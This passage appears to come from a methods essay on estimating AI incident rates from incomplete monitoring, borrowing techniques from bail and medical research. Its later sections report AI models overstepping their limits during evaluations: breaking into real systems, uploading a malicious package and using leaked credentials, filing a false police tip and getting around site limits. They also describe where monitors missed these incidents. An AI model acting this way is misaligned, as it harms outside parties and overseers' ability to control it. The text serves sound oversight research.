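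Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Its best-known use is in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied bail decisions in New York City. Kleinberg and colleagues had records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a hearing. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed 6.6 percentage points more of its defendants than the most lenient group and had 9.9% fewer missed hearings. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of extra people to jail from those the most lenient group released, missed hearings would have fallen by 20.1%. It could have achieved the 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more of the defendants.

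Kleinberg and colleagues also report larger gains from letting the algorithm make every decision. Missed hearings could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population could fall by up to 41.9% with no more missed hearings. The evidence for these figures is weaker because they involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants who went free.

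### Two teams and 20,000 flagged sessions

A strict investigator in incident monitoring is like a lenient judge, because both reveal more outcomes. Suppose a monitor flags 20,000 sessions and software randomly assigns 10,000 to each of two teams. Assume for now that each team always reaches the right verdict on the sessions it investigates.

| | Assigned | Investigated | Incidents confirmed | Confirmed per case investigated | Possible rate among assigned sessions |
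|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter team | 10,000 | 8,000 | 240 | 3.0% | 2.4% to 22.4% |
| Other team | 10,000 | 5,000 | 180 | 3.6% | 1.8% to 51.8% |

The last column gives the worst-case bounds for each team separately. The stricter team's sessions contained at least 240 incidents, and at most 2,240 if all 2,000 uninvestigated ones were incidents. Because the software assigned sessions at random, both teams' sessions have the same underlying rate, apart from chance differences, so it has to lie within both ranges. For any number of teams,

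lower bound = highest value among the teams of (confirmed ÷ assigned)

upper bound = lowest value among the teams of ((confirmed + uninvestigated) ÷ assigned)

Here the stricter team's range lies entirely inside the other's, so random assignment alone puts the rate between 2.4% and 22.4%.

The stricter team had the lower hit rate, 3.0% against 3.6%, because it also investigated cases that looked less suspicious, not because it received safer sessions. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) studies the same situation in policing, where officers can learn whether someone they stop is carrying contraband only by searching them. If officers search one racial group on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those searches will find anything, and an algorithm trained on the searches can rate that group as safer.

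To narrow the range further, the analyst needs to know how the two teams' choices relate. Suppose the stricter team would also have investigated everything that the other team did. Its 8,000 cases then consist of the 5,000 or so that the other team would have opened and about 3,000 more. Nobody can point to those 3,000 individually, but their yield follows from the totals:

yield of the extra cases = difference in incidents confirmed ÷ difference in cases investigated

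This rate is (240 − 180) ÷ 3,000, or 2%. If incidents are no more common in the 2,000 sessions that even the stricter team did not investigate, those sessions contain at most 40 incidents, and the upper bound falls from 22.4% to 2.8%.

The counts are small enough for chance to matter. If incidents are independent, the difference of 60 has a 95% interval of about 20 to 100, so the yield from the extra cases could be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.3%. The 2.8% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

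### If the choices aren't nested

Two assumptions reduced the upper bound from 22.4% to 2.8%, and either could be false. The first is that the stricter team would have opened everything the other team opened. Suppose instead that the other team specialises in payments and opened 1,000 sessions that the stricter team would have skipped, with 50 incidents among them. The stricter team's 2,000 unopened sessions would then include about 1,000 like these, with about 50 incidents. Its pile would contain at least 290 incidents, more than the supposed maximum of 280.

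The analyst can partly check the assumption that the stricter team would have opened everything the other team did. If it holds, the stricter team should confirm at least as many incidents of every type, apart from chance differences. If it confirmed 20 payment incidents and the other team confirmed 60, the assumption is wrong. Passing this check doesn't prove the assumption. The analyst can test it more directly by showing both teams the same few hundred sessions and asking each which ones it would open.

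The second assumption, that the leftover cases yield no more than the extra ones, holds if both teams start with the most suspicious sessions and work down. But Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter bail judges took the additional people they jailed from across the whole range of predicted risk, not only from the riskiest end. An investigation team might similarly skip cases because they are long or because nobody on the team reads the language of the log, and the leftover cases could then be as dangerous as any the team opened.

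The two teams' data can also test a triage model, a program that chooses which flagged sessions to open. The analyst takes the 8,000 sessions that the stricter team investigated, keeps the 5,000 that the model ranks highest and counts the incidents among them. If there are 205, the company could have done the same amount of work as the other team and found 25 more incidents. This test also uses contraction, and it doesn't require either assumption about how the two teams' choices relate.

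### Extrapolating past the strictest team

When there are many investigators, the analyst can compare the hit rates of those who open few cases and those who open more, then extend the trend to an investigator who opens every case. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, did this with 268 New York judges and 595,186 cases. They wanted to know how much of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants came from judges treating equally risky people differently. This required estimating the share of each group that would miss a hearing or be rearrested if every defendant were released.

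If a judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants, since her defendants are a random sample of the whole. Arnold and colleagues call this hypothetical judge "supremely lenient". They had no such judge, so they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a line, and read off its value at a release rate of 100%. They repeated this with a quadratic curve and with a local linear fit, which relies mainly on the most lenient judges.

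| Misconduct rate | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Among released defendants only | about 27% | about 33% |
| Worst-case bounds for all defendants | 20.4% to 43.7% | 23.1% to 53.6% |
| Extrapolated, straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% |
| Extrapolated, quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| Extrapolated, local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% |

All three extrapolations are well above the rates among released defendants, as expected if judges tend to release safer people. They differ by up to four percentage points, although they use the same data. The conclusion about discrimination was more robust. Depending on the fit, unequal treatment of equally risky defendants accounted for 62% to 79% of the 6.8-point gap in release rates. If white defendants' risk was 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have had to be 51.6% for that unequal treatment to disappear on average.

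Arnold and colleagues tested the extrapolation on a quantity they had for every defendant, the misconduct predicted from the defendant's file. They set aside the predictions for defendants who weren't released and extrapolated as before. The results were close to the true averages for all defendants, though the 95% interval for white defendants from the local linear fit narrowly missed the true average. An AI company could run the same check with session length or the monitor's severity score, which it has for every flagged session. A good result would be reassuring, but incidents could still follow a different pattern from session lengths.

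The two invented teams had hit rates of 3.6% with half the sessions opened and 3.0% with four fifths opened. A straight line through these two points reaches 2.6% with all sessions opened, which implies 20 incidents in the stricter team's 2,000 unopened sessions. If those sessions instead yield 2%, like the extra 3,000 that the stricter team opened, the overall rate is 2.8%. Two points aren't enough to tell which estimate is better. And if a tenth of the unopened sessions are incidents, because they include a type of failure that looks harmless to both teams, the true rate is 4.4%.

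Extrapolation is therefore more convincing when the strictest investigator leaves few cases unopened. Arnold and colleagues found that the bounds on average misconduct risk were half as wide at a release rate of 90% as at 80%. If the company had a third team that opened 9,500 of its 10,000 sessions, the worst-case range for that team would be 5 percentage points wide, compared with 20 for the stricter of the first two.

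Differences between investigators provide no evidence about cases that everyone treats alike, so they don't solve the overlap problem that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. In New York, judges almost always refused bail for murder, kidnapping, arson and serious drug charges, but these made up only about 0.8% of Arnold and colleagues' sample. Sessions that no AI safety team would open could be a much larger share. Neither team receives sessions that the monitor never flagged, so even a perfect estimate from the two teams describes only flagged sessions.

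### When teams differ in skill

Strictness is how many cases a team opens. Teams can also differ in how well they choose which cases to open and how well they recognise incidents in the cases they open.

Bail judges certainly seem to differ in how well they choose. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they used that discretion. Arnold and colleagues allow for such differences with a simple model. Adapted to incidents, it is

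hit rate = overall rate + ½ × skill × (1 − share of cases investigated)

A team that opens cases at random has zero skill, and its hit rate equals the overall rate. If the two invented teams are equally skilled, the formula gives an overall rate of 2.6%, the same as the straight line. If the stricter team opened its 8,000 cases at random and only the other team chose well, the overall rate would be 3.0%. This is above the earlier bound of 2.8% because a team that opens cases at random will miss some cases that the other team would have opened.

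In this model, a straight line gives the right answer if average skill is the same at every level of strictness. If average skill rises or falls steadily with strictness, a quadratic curve gives the right answer. Individual differences in skill can then average out across 268 judges, but not across two teams.

The other kind of skill, recognizing an incident in an opened case, matters less in court, where a clerk records whether the defendant appeared. An investigator has to decide whether a session was an incident, and a team that opens many cases may read each one faster and miss more incidents. Suppose the stricter team missed a fifth of the incidents in the sessions it opened, so that those sessions contained 300 incidents instead of 240. Then 4% of the extra 3,000 cases would have been incidents, and the upper bound would be 3.8% instead of 2.8%. The company can measure this by having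 the other team reinvestigate some sessions without seeing the first verdict.

### Testing how cases were assigned

All these calculations assume that the teams received similar cases. Suppose the stricter team works during the day, when more sessions go wrong, and would have confirmed 210 incidents by opening only the 5,000 cases the other team would have chosen. Its extra 3,000 cases then yielded 30 incidents, or 1%, instead of 2%.

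New York's judges weren't assigned completely at random either. A rotating calendar puts them on day and night shifts in each courthouse, and a coordinator spreads the cases between the open courtrooms. Arnold and colleagues therefore compared judges only within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year. Lawyers and police have little chance to choose the judge, because most defendants appear soon after their arrest. The researchers had to assume that a judge who is lenient in one courtroom is also lenient in others, but they got similar results when they relaxed this assumption.

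They then tested whether lenient judges had received different kinds of defendants. The p-value was 0.300 for white defendants and 0.101 for Black defendants. A p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if assignment was random, and researchers usually become concerned when it is below 0.05 or 0.10. An AI company can run the same kind of test on its records. If half of all flagged sessions involve browsing, the shares of browsing sessions the two teams receive should differ by less than about 1.4 percentage points in 95% of random assignments. A larger gap would be a reason to check how the software assigns cases.

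Such tests can't show whether the decision-maker affected the outcome other than through the decision itself. For instance, a judge who decides on release might also change a defendant's behaviour by setting a higher bail amount. Arnold and colleagues say the assumption that this doesn't happen is untestable but reasonable. AI investigators have an advantage here because the sessions they review are already over, so the review can't change what happened in them. But if the stricter team also bans more users, it can change what happens in later sessions, so the analyst should assign all of an account's sessions to the same team or leave out sessions that follow a ban.

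### Differences that AI companies already have

The work on AI incident databases by Kumar and colleagues and by Mengesha and colleagues doesn't use this design, and neither does the proposal in *Quantifying Automation Risk*. Another published analysis of AI incidents may use it, but the evidence for the method comes mainly from courts. Even a recent paper on selective labels, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, takes its examples from bail, credit and health care. But AI companies do investigate some cases more strictly than others in their ordinary work, and three of these differences look usable.

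**A queue shared by reviewers** most closely resembles the bail studies. If software gives the next flagged session to whoever is free, reviewers on the same shift should receive similar cases. This isn't true if senior staff take the difficult cases, the software routes cases by language or product, or reviewers can return cases to the queue. Reviewers may also open fewer cases when many alarming ones arrive at once, so that strictness depends on the incidents it is meant to help measure. The analyst can avoid this last problem by comparing reviewers only within the same hour or day. She also needs a log of who received each session, including those they closed unread.

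**A staggered roll-out of a monitor** can reveal outcomes in sessions that nobody watched before. If the invented company connects its browsing servers to the monitor in random order, the servers connected by any given week are a random sample of them all, and the company can use their incident rate to estimate the rate on the others. The estimate is unreliable if engineers start with the servers that are easiest to change, or if customers who dislike logging move to servers that aren't connected yet.

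**A changed flagging threshold** guarantees that the nesting assumption holds, as long as the scoring hasn't changed. If the monitor used to flag sessions that scored above 0.9 and now flags those above 0.7, it still flags everything it would have flagged before. Investigators then find out how often sessions between 0.7 and 0.9 contain incidents, which helps them judge how many incidents there may be below 0.7.

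Companies tend to lower a threshold after a bad incident or when they release a new model, so sessions from before and after the change may not be comparable. The analyst can avoid comparing the two periods by using only sessions flagged after the change and sorting them by score. But the lower threshold also sends investigators more cases. If the number of investigators stays the same, they will open a smaller share of the cases or read each one less carefully, and that alone could make the yield for scores between 0.7 and 0.9 look low.

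## Audit random samples and search old logs

An analyst who compares investigators learns only about sessions that the monitor flagged. To learn about the rest, a company can use an *audit sample*, a set of sessions that software picks at random and people review in full, whether or not they were flagged. Most of the calculations so far rely on the assumption that monitoring finds every incident in the sessions it covers. An audit sample lets the company drop that assumption.

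### One audit for each gap

The invented company recorded 1,200 incidents in 600,000 monitored sessions, leaving 598,800 monitored sessions with no recorded incident. Its reviewers read a random sample of 5,000 of these and found 3 incidents. Each sampled session represents about 120 sessions, so the estimate is about 360 missed incidents. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 3 incidents, and its 95% interval runs from about 74 to 1,050.

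The *detection rate* is the share of incidents in monitored sessions that the monitoring finds. Here it is 1,200 out of 1,560, or 77%, but it could be anywhere from 53% to 94%, given the interval for missed incidents.

The second audit samples the 400,000 unmonitored sessions. Suppose the company's servers kept logs of these sessions, but nobody scanned them. Reviewers read 2,000, again chosen at random, and find 16 incidents, or 8 per 1,000, with an interval of 4.6 to 13.0.

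| Where the incidents were | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored sessions, recorded | 1,200 | Exact count |
| Monitored sessions, missed | 360 | 74 to 1,050 |
| Unmonitored sessions | 3,200 | 1,800 to 5,200 |
| All sessions | 4,760 | About 3,400 to 6,900 |

The overall rate is therefore about 4.8 per 1,000, with an interval of roughly 3.4 to 6.9. Without any assumptions about the unmonitored sessions, the range was 1.2 to 401.2. Reading 7,000 of the million sessions removed nearly all of that range, but the company still can't tell whether it has kept its promise to stay below 5. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the second audit. If reviewers read 8,000 unmonitored sessions and found incidents at the same rate, the interval would shrink to about 4.0 to 5.9.

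The audit's rate of 8 per 1,000 is higher than the 5.5 that reweighting gave for unmonitored use, but the difference doesn't prove that customers with something to hide avoid logging. It could be chance, since about one sample in eleven would contain 16 or more incidents even if the true rate were 5.5. Reweighting also left out incidents that monitoring missed. If monitoring catches 77% of incidents in both coding and browsing, the corrected estimate is about 7.2 per 1,000, which is close to the audit's rate.

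The second audit is possible only because the logs exist. Without them, the company would have to log a random sample of future sessions, so it would learn about next month instead of last month. Neither method covers sessions under contracts that forbid logging.

### Mistakes by the reviewers

So far the reviewers have made no errors, but when incidents are rare, even a few false alarms can badly distort the count. A reviewer who wrongly confirms one harmless session in 2,000 will report two or three false incidents in 5,000 sessions, and the first audit found only 3 incidents. A second person should therefore check every incident a reviewer confirms, which takes little work because there are so few.

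Missed incidents are harder to measure. The company can slip some known incidents into the audit samples and count how many the reviewers recognise. If they recognise 80%, the audits found only 80% of what was there, and the estimated overall rate rises from 4.8 to about 5.7 per 1,000.

The same applies when a language model reads the logs. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' break-ins, Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify text and said it couldn't check all of the classifications by hand. It had more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in an absolute rate from a single classifier, because an error that affects both sides of a comparison partly cancels out. An incident rate is an absolute rate, so a company that uses a model to audit sessions needs people to recheck a random sample of its work, including sessions it marked clean.

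### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose the 2,000 unmonitored sessions had contained no incidents at all. The estimate would be zero, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent sessions are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. So a clean sample of *n* sessions rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about

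3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 2,000 clean sessions the limit is 1.5 per 1,000.

To rule out a rate of 1 incident per 100,000 sessions, the company needs about 300,000 sessions with no incidents. A sample of 100,000 is too small because, at that rate, it has a 37% chance of containing no incident. At ten minutes a session, reviewing 300,000 would take one full-time reviewer about 28 years. If the sample contained a single incident, the company would need about 474,000 sessions to rule out the same rate.

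These figures assume that the reviewer catches every incident. A reviewer who recognises half of them needs 600,000 clean sessions. The figures also assume that sessions are independent, but a faulty update could affect none of the sampled sessions and most of next week's. Random audits are good at measuring failures that happen a few times in a thousand sessions, but a company can't read enough sessions to measure sabotage that happens once in a million.

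### Looking harder where incidents are likely

In an audit, the analyst can take more sessions from the groups that worry her, as long as she knows each session's chance of selection and weights the results to compensate.

Suppose 20,000 of the company's clean-looking monitored sessions scored just below the flagging threshold and contain 300 of the 360 missed incidents. The other 578,800 sessions contain 60. Reviewers read 1,000 of the near-threshold sessions, or 1 in 20, and 4,000 of the others, or about 1 in 145. They should expect to find 15 incidents in the near-threshold group, each with a weight of 20, and usually none among the others. The estimate still averages 360, but with the same 5,000 reviews its typical error drops from about 210 to about 120. The company also gets about 15 missed incidents to learn from instead of 3.

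The analyst needs the 4,000 reviews of low-scoring sessions, even though they usually find nothing, because without them she would have to assume that those sessions are clean, which is what she wanted to test. Even if all 4,000 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 430 incidents in that group. Each incident found there adds 145 to the estimate, so she should report how much of the total comes from each group.

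Anthropic used weights of this kind on its training data to estimate how often its models, in certain computer-use tasks, took reckless, dishonest or risky actions and justified them by saying that a website was simulated. It sampled episodes from families of tasks, graded them, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. The estimates were 0.14% for Claude Mythos 5 late in training and 0.022% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

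A company must also decide how many reviews to pay for. Dennis Wei studied a version of this problem in 2021, for decisions such as loans, where a lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. An outcome observed early can improve many later decisions, so it can be worth lending to someone who looks slightly too risky. Wei showed that, for applicants who look alike, the best policy is an approval threshold that becomes stricter as the lender observes more outcomes. By the same reasoning, a company should audit a new product heavily and cut back as its estimates settle.

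An AI company shouldn't copy the part of Wei's policy that lets a lender stop lending to a group permanently. Once she stops, she gets no new labels from the group, so she has no new evidence that could lead her to resume. Stopping may be the best choice if the group's repayment rate never changes. But an AI company replaces its models every few months, and what it learned about the old model may not apply to the new one. It needs to keep some audits going in every product and increase them after each release.

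### Two lists of the same incidents

A company that can't afford a large audit may already have two separate records of incidents. Suppose its monitor found 90 incidents last year, its staff independently noticed 40, and 30 were on both lists. Together they found 100 different incidents. *Capture-recapture* uses the overlap to estimate how many both missed. The name comes from ecologists, who mark a catch of fish, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

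The monitor found 30 of the 40 incidents that staff noticed, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all incidents, its 90 finds imply a total of 120:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 90 × 40 ÷ 30 = 120

So both would have missed 20. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 103 to 136.

The calculation assumes that an incident the staff noticed is no easier for the monitor to find than any other. This is usually false. Suppose there were 200 incidents, 80 of them obvious and 120 quiet. The monitor catches 72 of the obvious ones and 18 of the quiet ones, while staff notice 32 and 8. If the monitor and the staff find incidents independently within each kind, both find about 29 of the same obvious incidents and 1 of the same quiet ones. The analyst gets the same counts as before, 90 from the monitor, 40 from staff and 30 from both, and so the same estimate of 120, although 200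 incidents happened. Quiet incidents that neither could ever find would not affect these counts.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if staff mostly work with products that the monitor doesn't cover, because few incidents then appear on both lists. It also happens if the analyst fails to match incidents that do appear on both. Missing 5 of the 30 matches raises the estimate from 120 to 144. But in AI monitoring both lists probably favour the same conspicuous cases, in which case 120 is better read as a minimum. Using a random audit as the second list avoids this problem because it doesn't favour easy cases, provided its reviewers can recognise the hard ones.

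OpenAI made this kind of comparison in March 2026, when it said that the monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged everything employees had independently reported, as well as other behaviour. When the overlap is complete, the formula gives an estimated total equal to the monitor's count, which would mean the monitor missed nothing.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 10 cases, a monitor that missed a quarter of such cases would still have had about a 6% chance of catching them all. If they had reported 100 and the monitor had caught them all, a miss rate above 3% would be unlikely. The comparison only covers behaviour that people notice during their work, such as a deleted file or an agent that ignores an instruction. Employees and the monitor might both miss an agent that quietly put a flaw in someone's code. OpenAI's statement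 is therefore reasonable evidence that its monitor catches conspicuous misbehaviour, but weak evidence about sabotage.

### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

A company that has stored its records can search them for incidents it missed. Anthropic did this on a very large scale in 2026, and its count of serious incidents changed during the search.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what a model did in each run. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day, Anthropic had found the three break-ins, which occurred across six runs. Neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything before being notified. Comparing Anthropic's list with victims'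 complaints would not have helped, because there were no complaints.

Anthropic's first search was quick but incomplete. It relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. A scan of the missed transcripts turned up a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The earliest of the first three incidents was from April.

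Rereading the first 141,000 transcripts, however carefully, would not have found the fourth incident, because it wasn't among them. An audit sample has the same weakness, since reviewers can draw it only from listed sessions. In this case, the gap was discovered because someone had to compile the material for an outsider.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

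All four came from evaluations that the same outside firm had built. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The four are therefore closer to one cause with four results than to four independent failures, and dividing four by 481 million would be a poor estimate of how often Claude breaks into systems.

The company also changed its view of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about their beliefs, and that the behaviour did reflect misalignment. A record that counted only misaligned behaviour would have gone from zero incidents to several, though nothing new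 had happened. Audits should therefore include some cases that investigators have already classified or dismissed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups a further batch of cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says the known ones had minimal real-world impact.

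One of them was a false tip about an unsolved homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip was submitted on 18 July and that, according to the police, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The department's systems had marked the tip as spam and it had no effect on an investigation, but it sat in Anthropic's records for ten weeks. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the police called the delay unacceptable.

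The September search of 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as bad as the first four, which is consistent with the less severe October cases. Without the severity threshold, the result would wrongly suggest that there were no other incidents at all. A search result therefore needs to be reported with its severity threshold, and also with its date. The January incident took about seven months to surface, so a count for the most recent few months will probably grow.

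### The 472 million transcripts that nobody read

The first stage passed over about 472 million transcripts. As with any two-stage monitor, the second stage couldn't catch incidents that the first missed, so the September result depends on how well the first stage worked.

Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the first stage works, because a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also a favourable test, since they shared a cause and the people who designed the search already knew what they looked like.

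The better argument for the first stage is that a model has to reach an outside system over a network to break into it, and this normally leaves an address in the transcript. This argument is strong for break-ins over the internet, but it depends on complete transcripts and doesn't cover harm inside the company's own systems.

A random audit of the unread transcripts could show whether the first stage has a large, common failure. If reviewers read 30,000 and found nothing, the rate of incidents among the unread ones would be below 1 in 10,000, but there could still be about 47,000 incidents. To show that there were fewer than 100, reviewers would need about 14 million clean transcripts, more than the second stage read. They would do better to sample heavily where missed incidents are most likely, such as in evaluations by the same outside firm and in very long runs. The runs in the four incidents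 each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Network logs would be a more useful check because they record a machine's connections to the internet regardless of what the model wrote. An analyst could list all the runs with outside connections and check how many the first stage had picked out. This would measure the first stage's detection rate without relying on known incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs of the evaluation environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

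METR could independently check the whole search. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents, gives it transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

METR's other work on Anthropic is separate from this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. In November METR published a longer investigation of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that investigation as separate from the probe into the hacking incidents. Until METR reports on the incidents,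 the finding of four serious cases rests on Anthropic's own search.

### Replaying incidents through the monitors

Once a company has confirmed some incidents, it can run its monitors on the old transcripts to see which incidents each monitor would have caught. Anthropic did this with the first three break-ins, and the results varied widely between monitors.

The company had recently built monitors to stop agents from leaving their test environments, and these caught the behaviour reliably. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that monitors would catch failures their designers haven't thought of. The classifiers that block hacking requests in released models would have blocked all three incidents, but they also flag so much legitimate testing that the company doesn't use them in hacking evaluations. A monitor that flagged every session would have a perfect detection rate, so a detection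 rate means little without the number of false alarms. A third system, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, would have stopped two of the three incidents.

An offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have flagged two of the incidents but missed the one that Anthropic found most concerning. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a company's database. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in that run, compared with about 50% in the attack by Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says it is making its offline monitoring more robust and has added another classifier aimed at incidents like these.

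Detecting two of three cases would be a rate of 67%, but with so few cases the confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. Which case the monitor missed matters more than the rate. If whatever makes an incident worse also makes it harder to detect, detection depends on the outcome, and the missing-at-random assumption fails even within monitored sessions.

An overall detection rate can hide a much lower rate for severe incidents. Suppose monitored sessions contain 1,000 minor incidents and 10 severe ones, and the monitor catches 900 of the minor ones and 1 of the severe ones. Its overall detection rate is 89%. An analyst who divided the number of severe incidents caught by 0.89 would estimate that there had been about one, when there were ten.

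She should therefore estimate the detection rate separately for each level of severity. Random audits will seldom contain a severe incident, so she has to rely on replays and staged incidents for those. To stage an incident, testers create a transcript of a serious failure and check whether the monitor flags it. Replays cover only incidents that somebody has already found. Staged incidents can include kinds that nobody has seen, but they test the monitor only on failures the testers imagined.

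Staged tests can't supply the incident rate either. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, and Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. The test used software to try to provoke such actions, and the company doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use. If they arose in one session in a million, an 82% rate would mean less than one incident per million sessions.

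### Outcomes that no audit can recover

Some outcomes are missing because the event was interrupted. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through deleting a database, no log will show whether the agent would have finished. Audits and searches of old records can't recover that outcome, so the company has to rely on judgement.

Doctors have the same difficulty with patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, in many cases because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive. They chose from seven categories, ranging from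 no chance to more likely than not.

The researchers kept these patients separate from those with known outcomes, testing predictions against real outcomes where these existed and against the experts' estimates where they didn't. The simpler approach had been to count all these patients as people who wouldn't have recovered, but a model trained that way largely learns to predict when doctors give up. Models that looked about equally good at ranking patients with known outcomes could give very different predictions for the others. Pushing a model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes.

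That doesn't show which model was right, because the experts could be wrong and nobody can check. The researchers treat the estimates as evidence of what experts believe, and note that experts may disagree because of uncertainty about the patient rather than careless reading.

An AI company could handle interrupted sessions the same way. Suppose the invented company's software stopped 500 sessions, and several reviewers independently estimated the chance that each would have ended in an incident. If their overall average is 20%, the company would estimate that it prevented 100 incidents. If individual reviewers' averages range from 10% to 40%, the estimate ranges from 50 to 200. The company should report this estimate beside the 4,760 incidents estimated from its audits, but not add the two, because the prevented incidents never happened and their number depends on reviewers' judgment.

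Unlike doctors, the company can also rerun the model from the moment of interruption in a simulated setting. Anthropic tried something similar with the third incident, in which an internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, the model carried on attacking in most of the new runs, so stopping may have been luck. Reruns can mislead because the simulated replies may be unrealistic and the model may simply continue what it was already doing. But reviewers can repeat them many times and check their estimates against the results.

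## Work out whether monitoring changes the outcomes

A monitor that stops an agent halfway through deleting a database changes the session's outcome as well as observing it. The invented company's estimates have so far assumed that monitored sessions would have gone the same way unmonitored. If that is false, incident rates can differ between monitored and unmonitored sessions because the company monitors different kinds of sessions, because monitoring changes what happens in them, or both.

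### Two outcomes for every session

Statisticians separate these reasons by giving each session two *potential outcomes*, its result with monitoring and its result without. Only one of them ever happens. If the monitor stopped a deletion that would have gone through, the outcome with monitoring is "no incident" and the outcome without it is "incident". The gap between the unmonitored rate and the monitored rate is then the sum of two parts:

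selection part = rate that unmonitored sessions would have had under monitoring − monitored rate

effect part = unmonitored rate − rate that the same sessions would have had under monitoring

The company's monitor found 700 incidents in 100,000 browsing sessions. Suppose it also stopped 300 attempts in other sessions from that group, that all 300 would have become incidents, and that it blocked nothing in coding sessions. Without monitoring, those 100,000 browsing sessions would have had 1,000 incidents, or 10 per 1,000. At that rate, the 300,000 unmonitored browsing sessions had 3,000 incidents. Adding the 100 from unmonitored coding sessions gives 3,100 incidents in 400,000 sessions, so the unmonitored rate is 7.75 per 1,000 instead of the 5.5 that reweighting gave.

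| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | With monitoring | Without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The 600,000 monitored sessions | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| The 400,000 unmonitored sessions | 5.5 | 7.75 |
| All sessions | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The gap between 2.0 and 7.75 is 5.75. Selection accounts for 3.5 of it and the effect of monitoring for the other 2.25.

Even perfect reweighting would give 5.5, because the records don't include incidents that the monitor prevented. That figure correctly estimates what would have happened if the company had monitored those 400,000 sessions too. Adding more features wouldn't change it to 7.75, and neither would choosing the monitored sessions by lottery, since the monitor would still block attempts in those sessions.

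The rate an analyst needs therefore depends on her question. For last year's overall incident rate, she adds the 1,200 incidents in monitored sessions to the 3,100 in unmonitored ones and gets 4.3 per 1,000 sessions. To advise on extending the monitor, she needs its effect on the sessions it doesn't yet cover, where it would have prevented 900 incidents, or 2.25 per 1,000. Its effect on the sessions it already covers is only 0.5 per 1,000, because most of them are coding sessions. A company that relied on that lower figure would underestimate the benefit of extending the monitor.

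A random audit of stored logs from unmonitored sessions estimates the 7.75 per 1,000 directly, but it can't explain the gap. The audit in the previous section found 8 per 1,000, which is about equally consistent with blocked attempts and with incidents that the monitor missed.

### Counting the attempts that the monitor blocked

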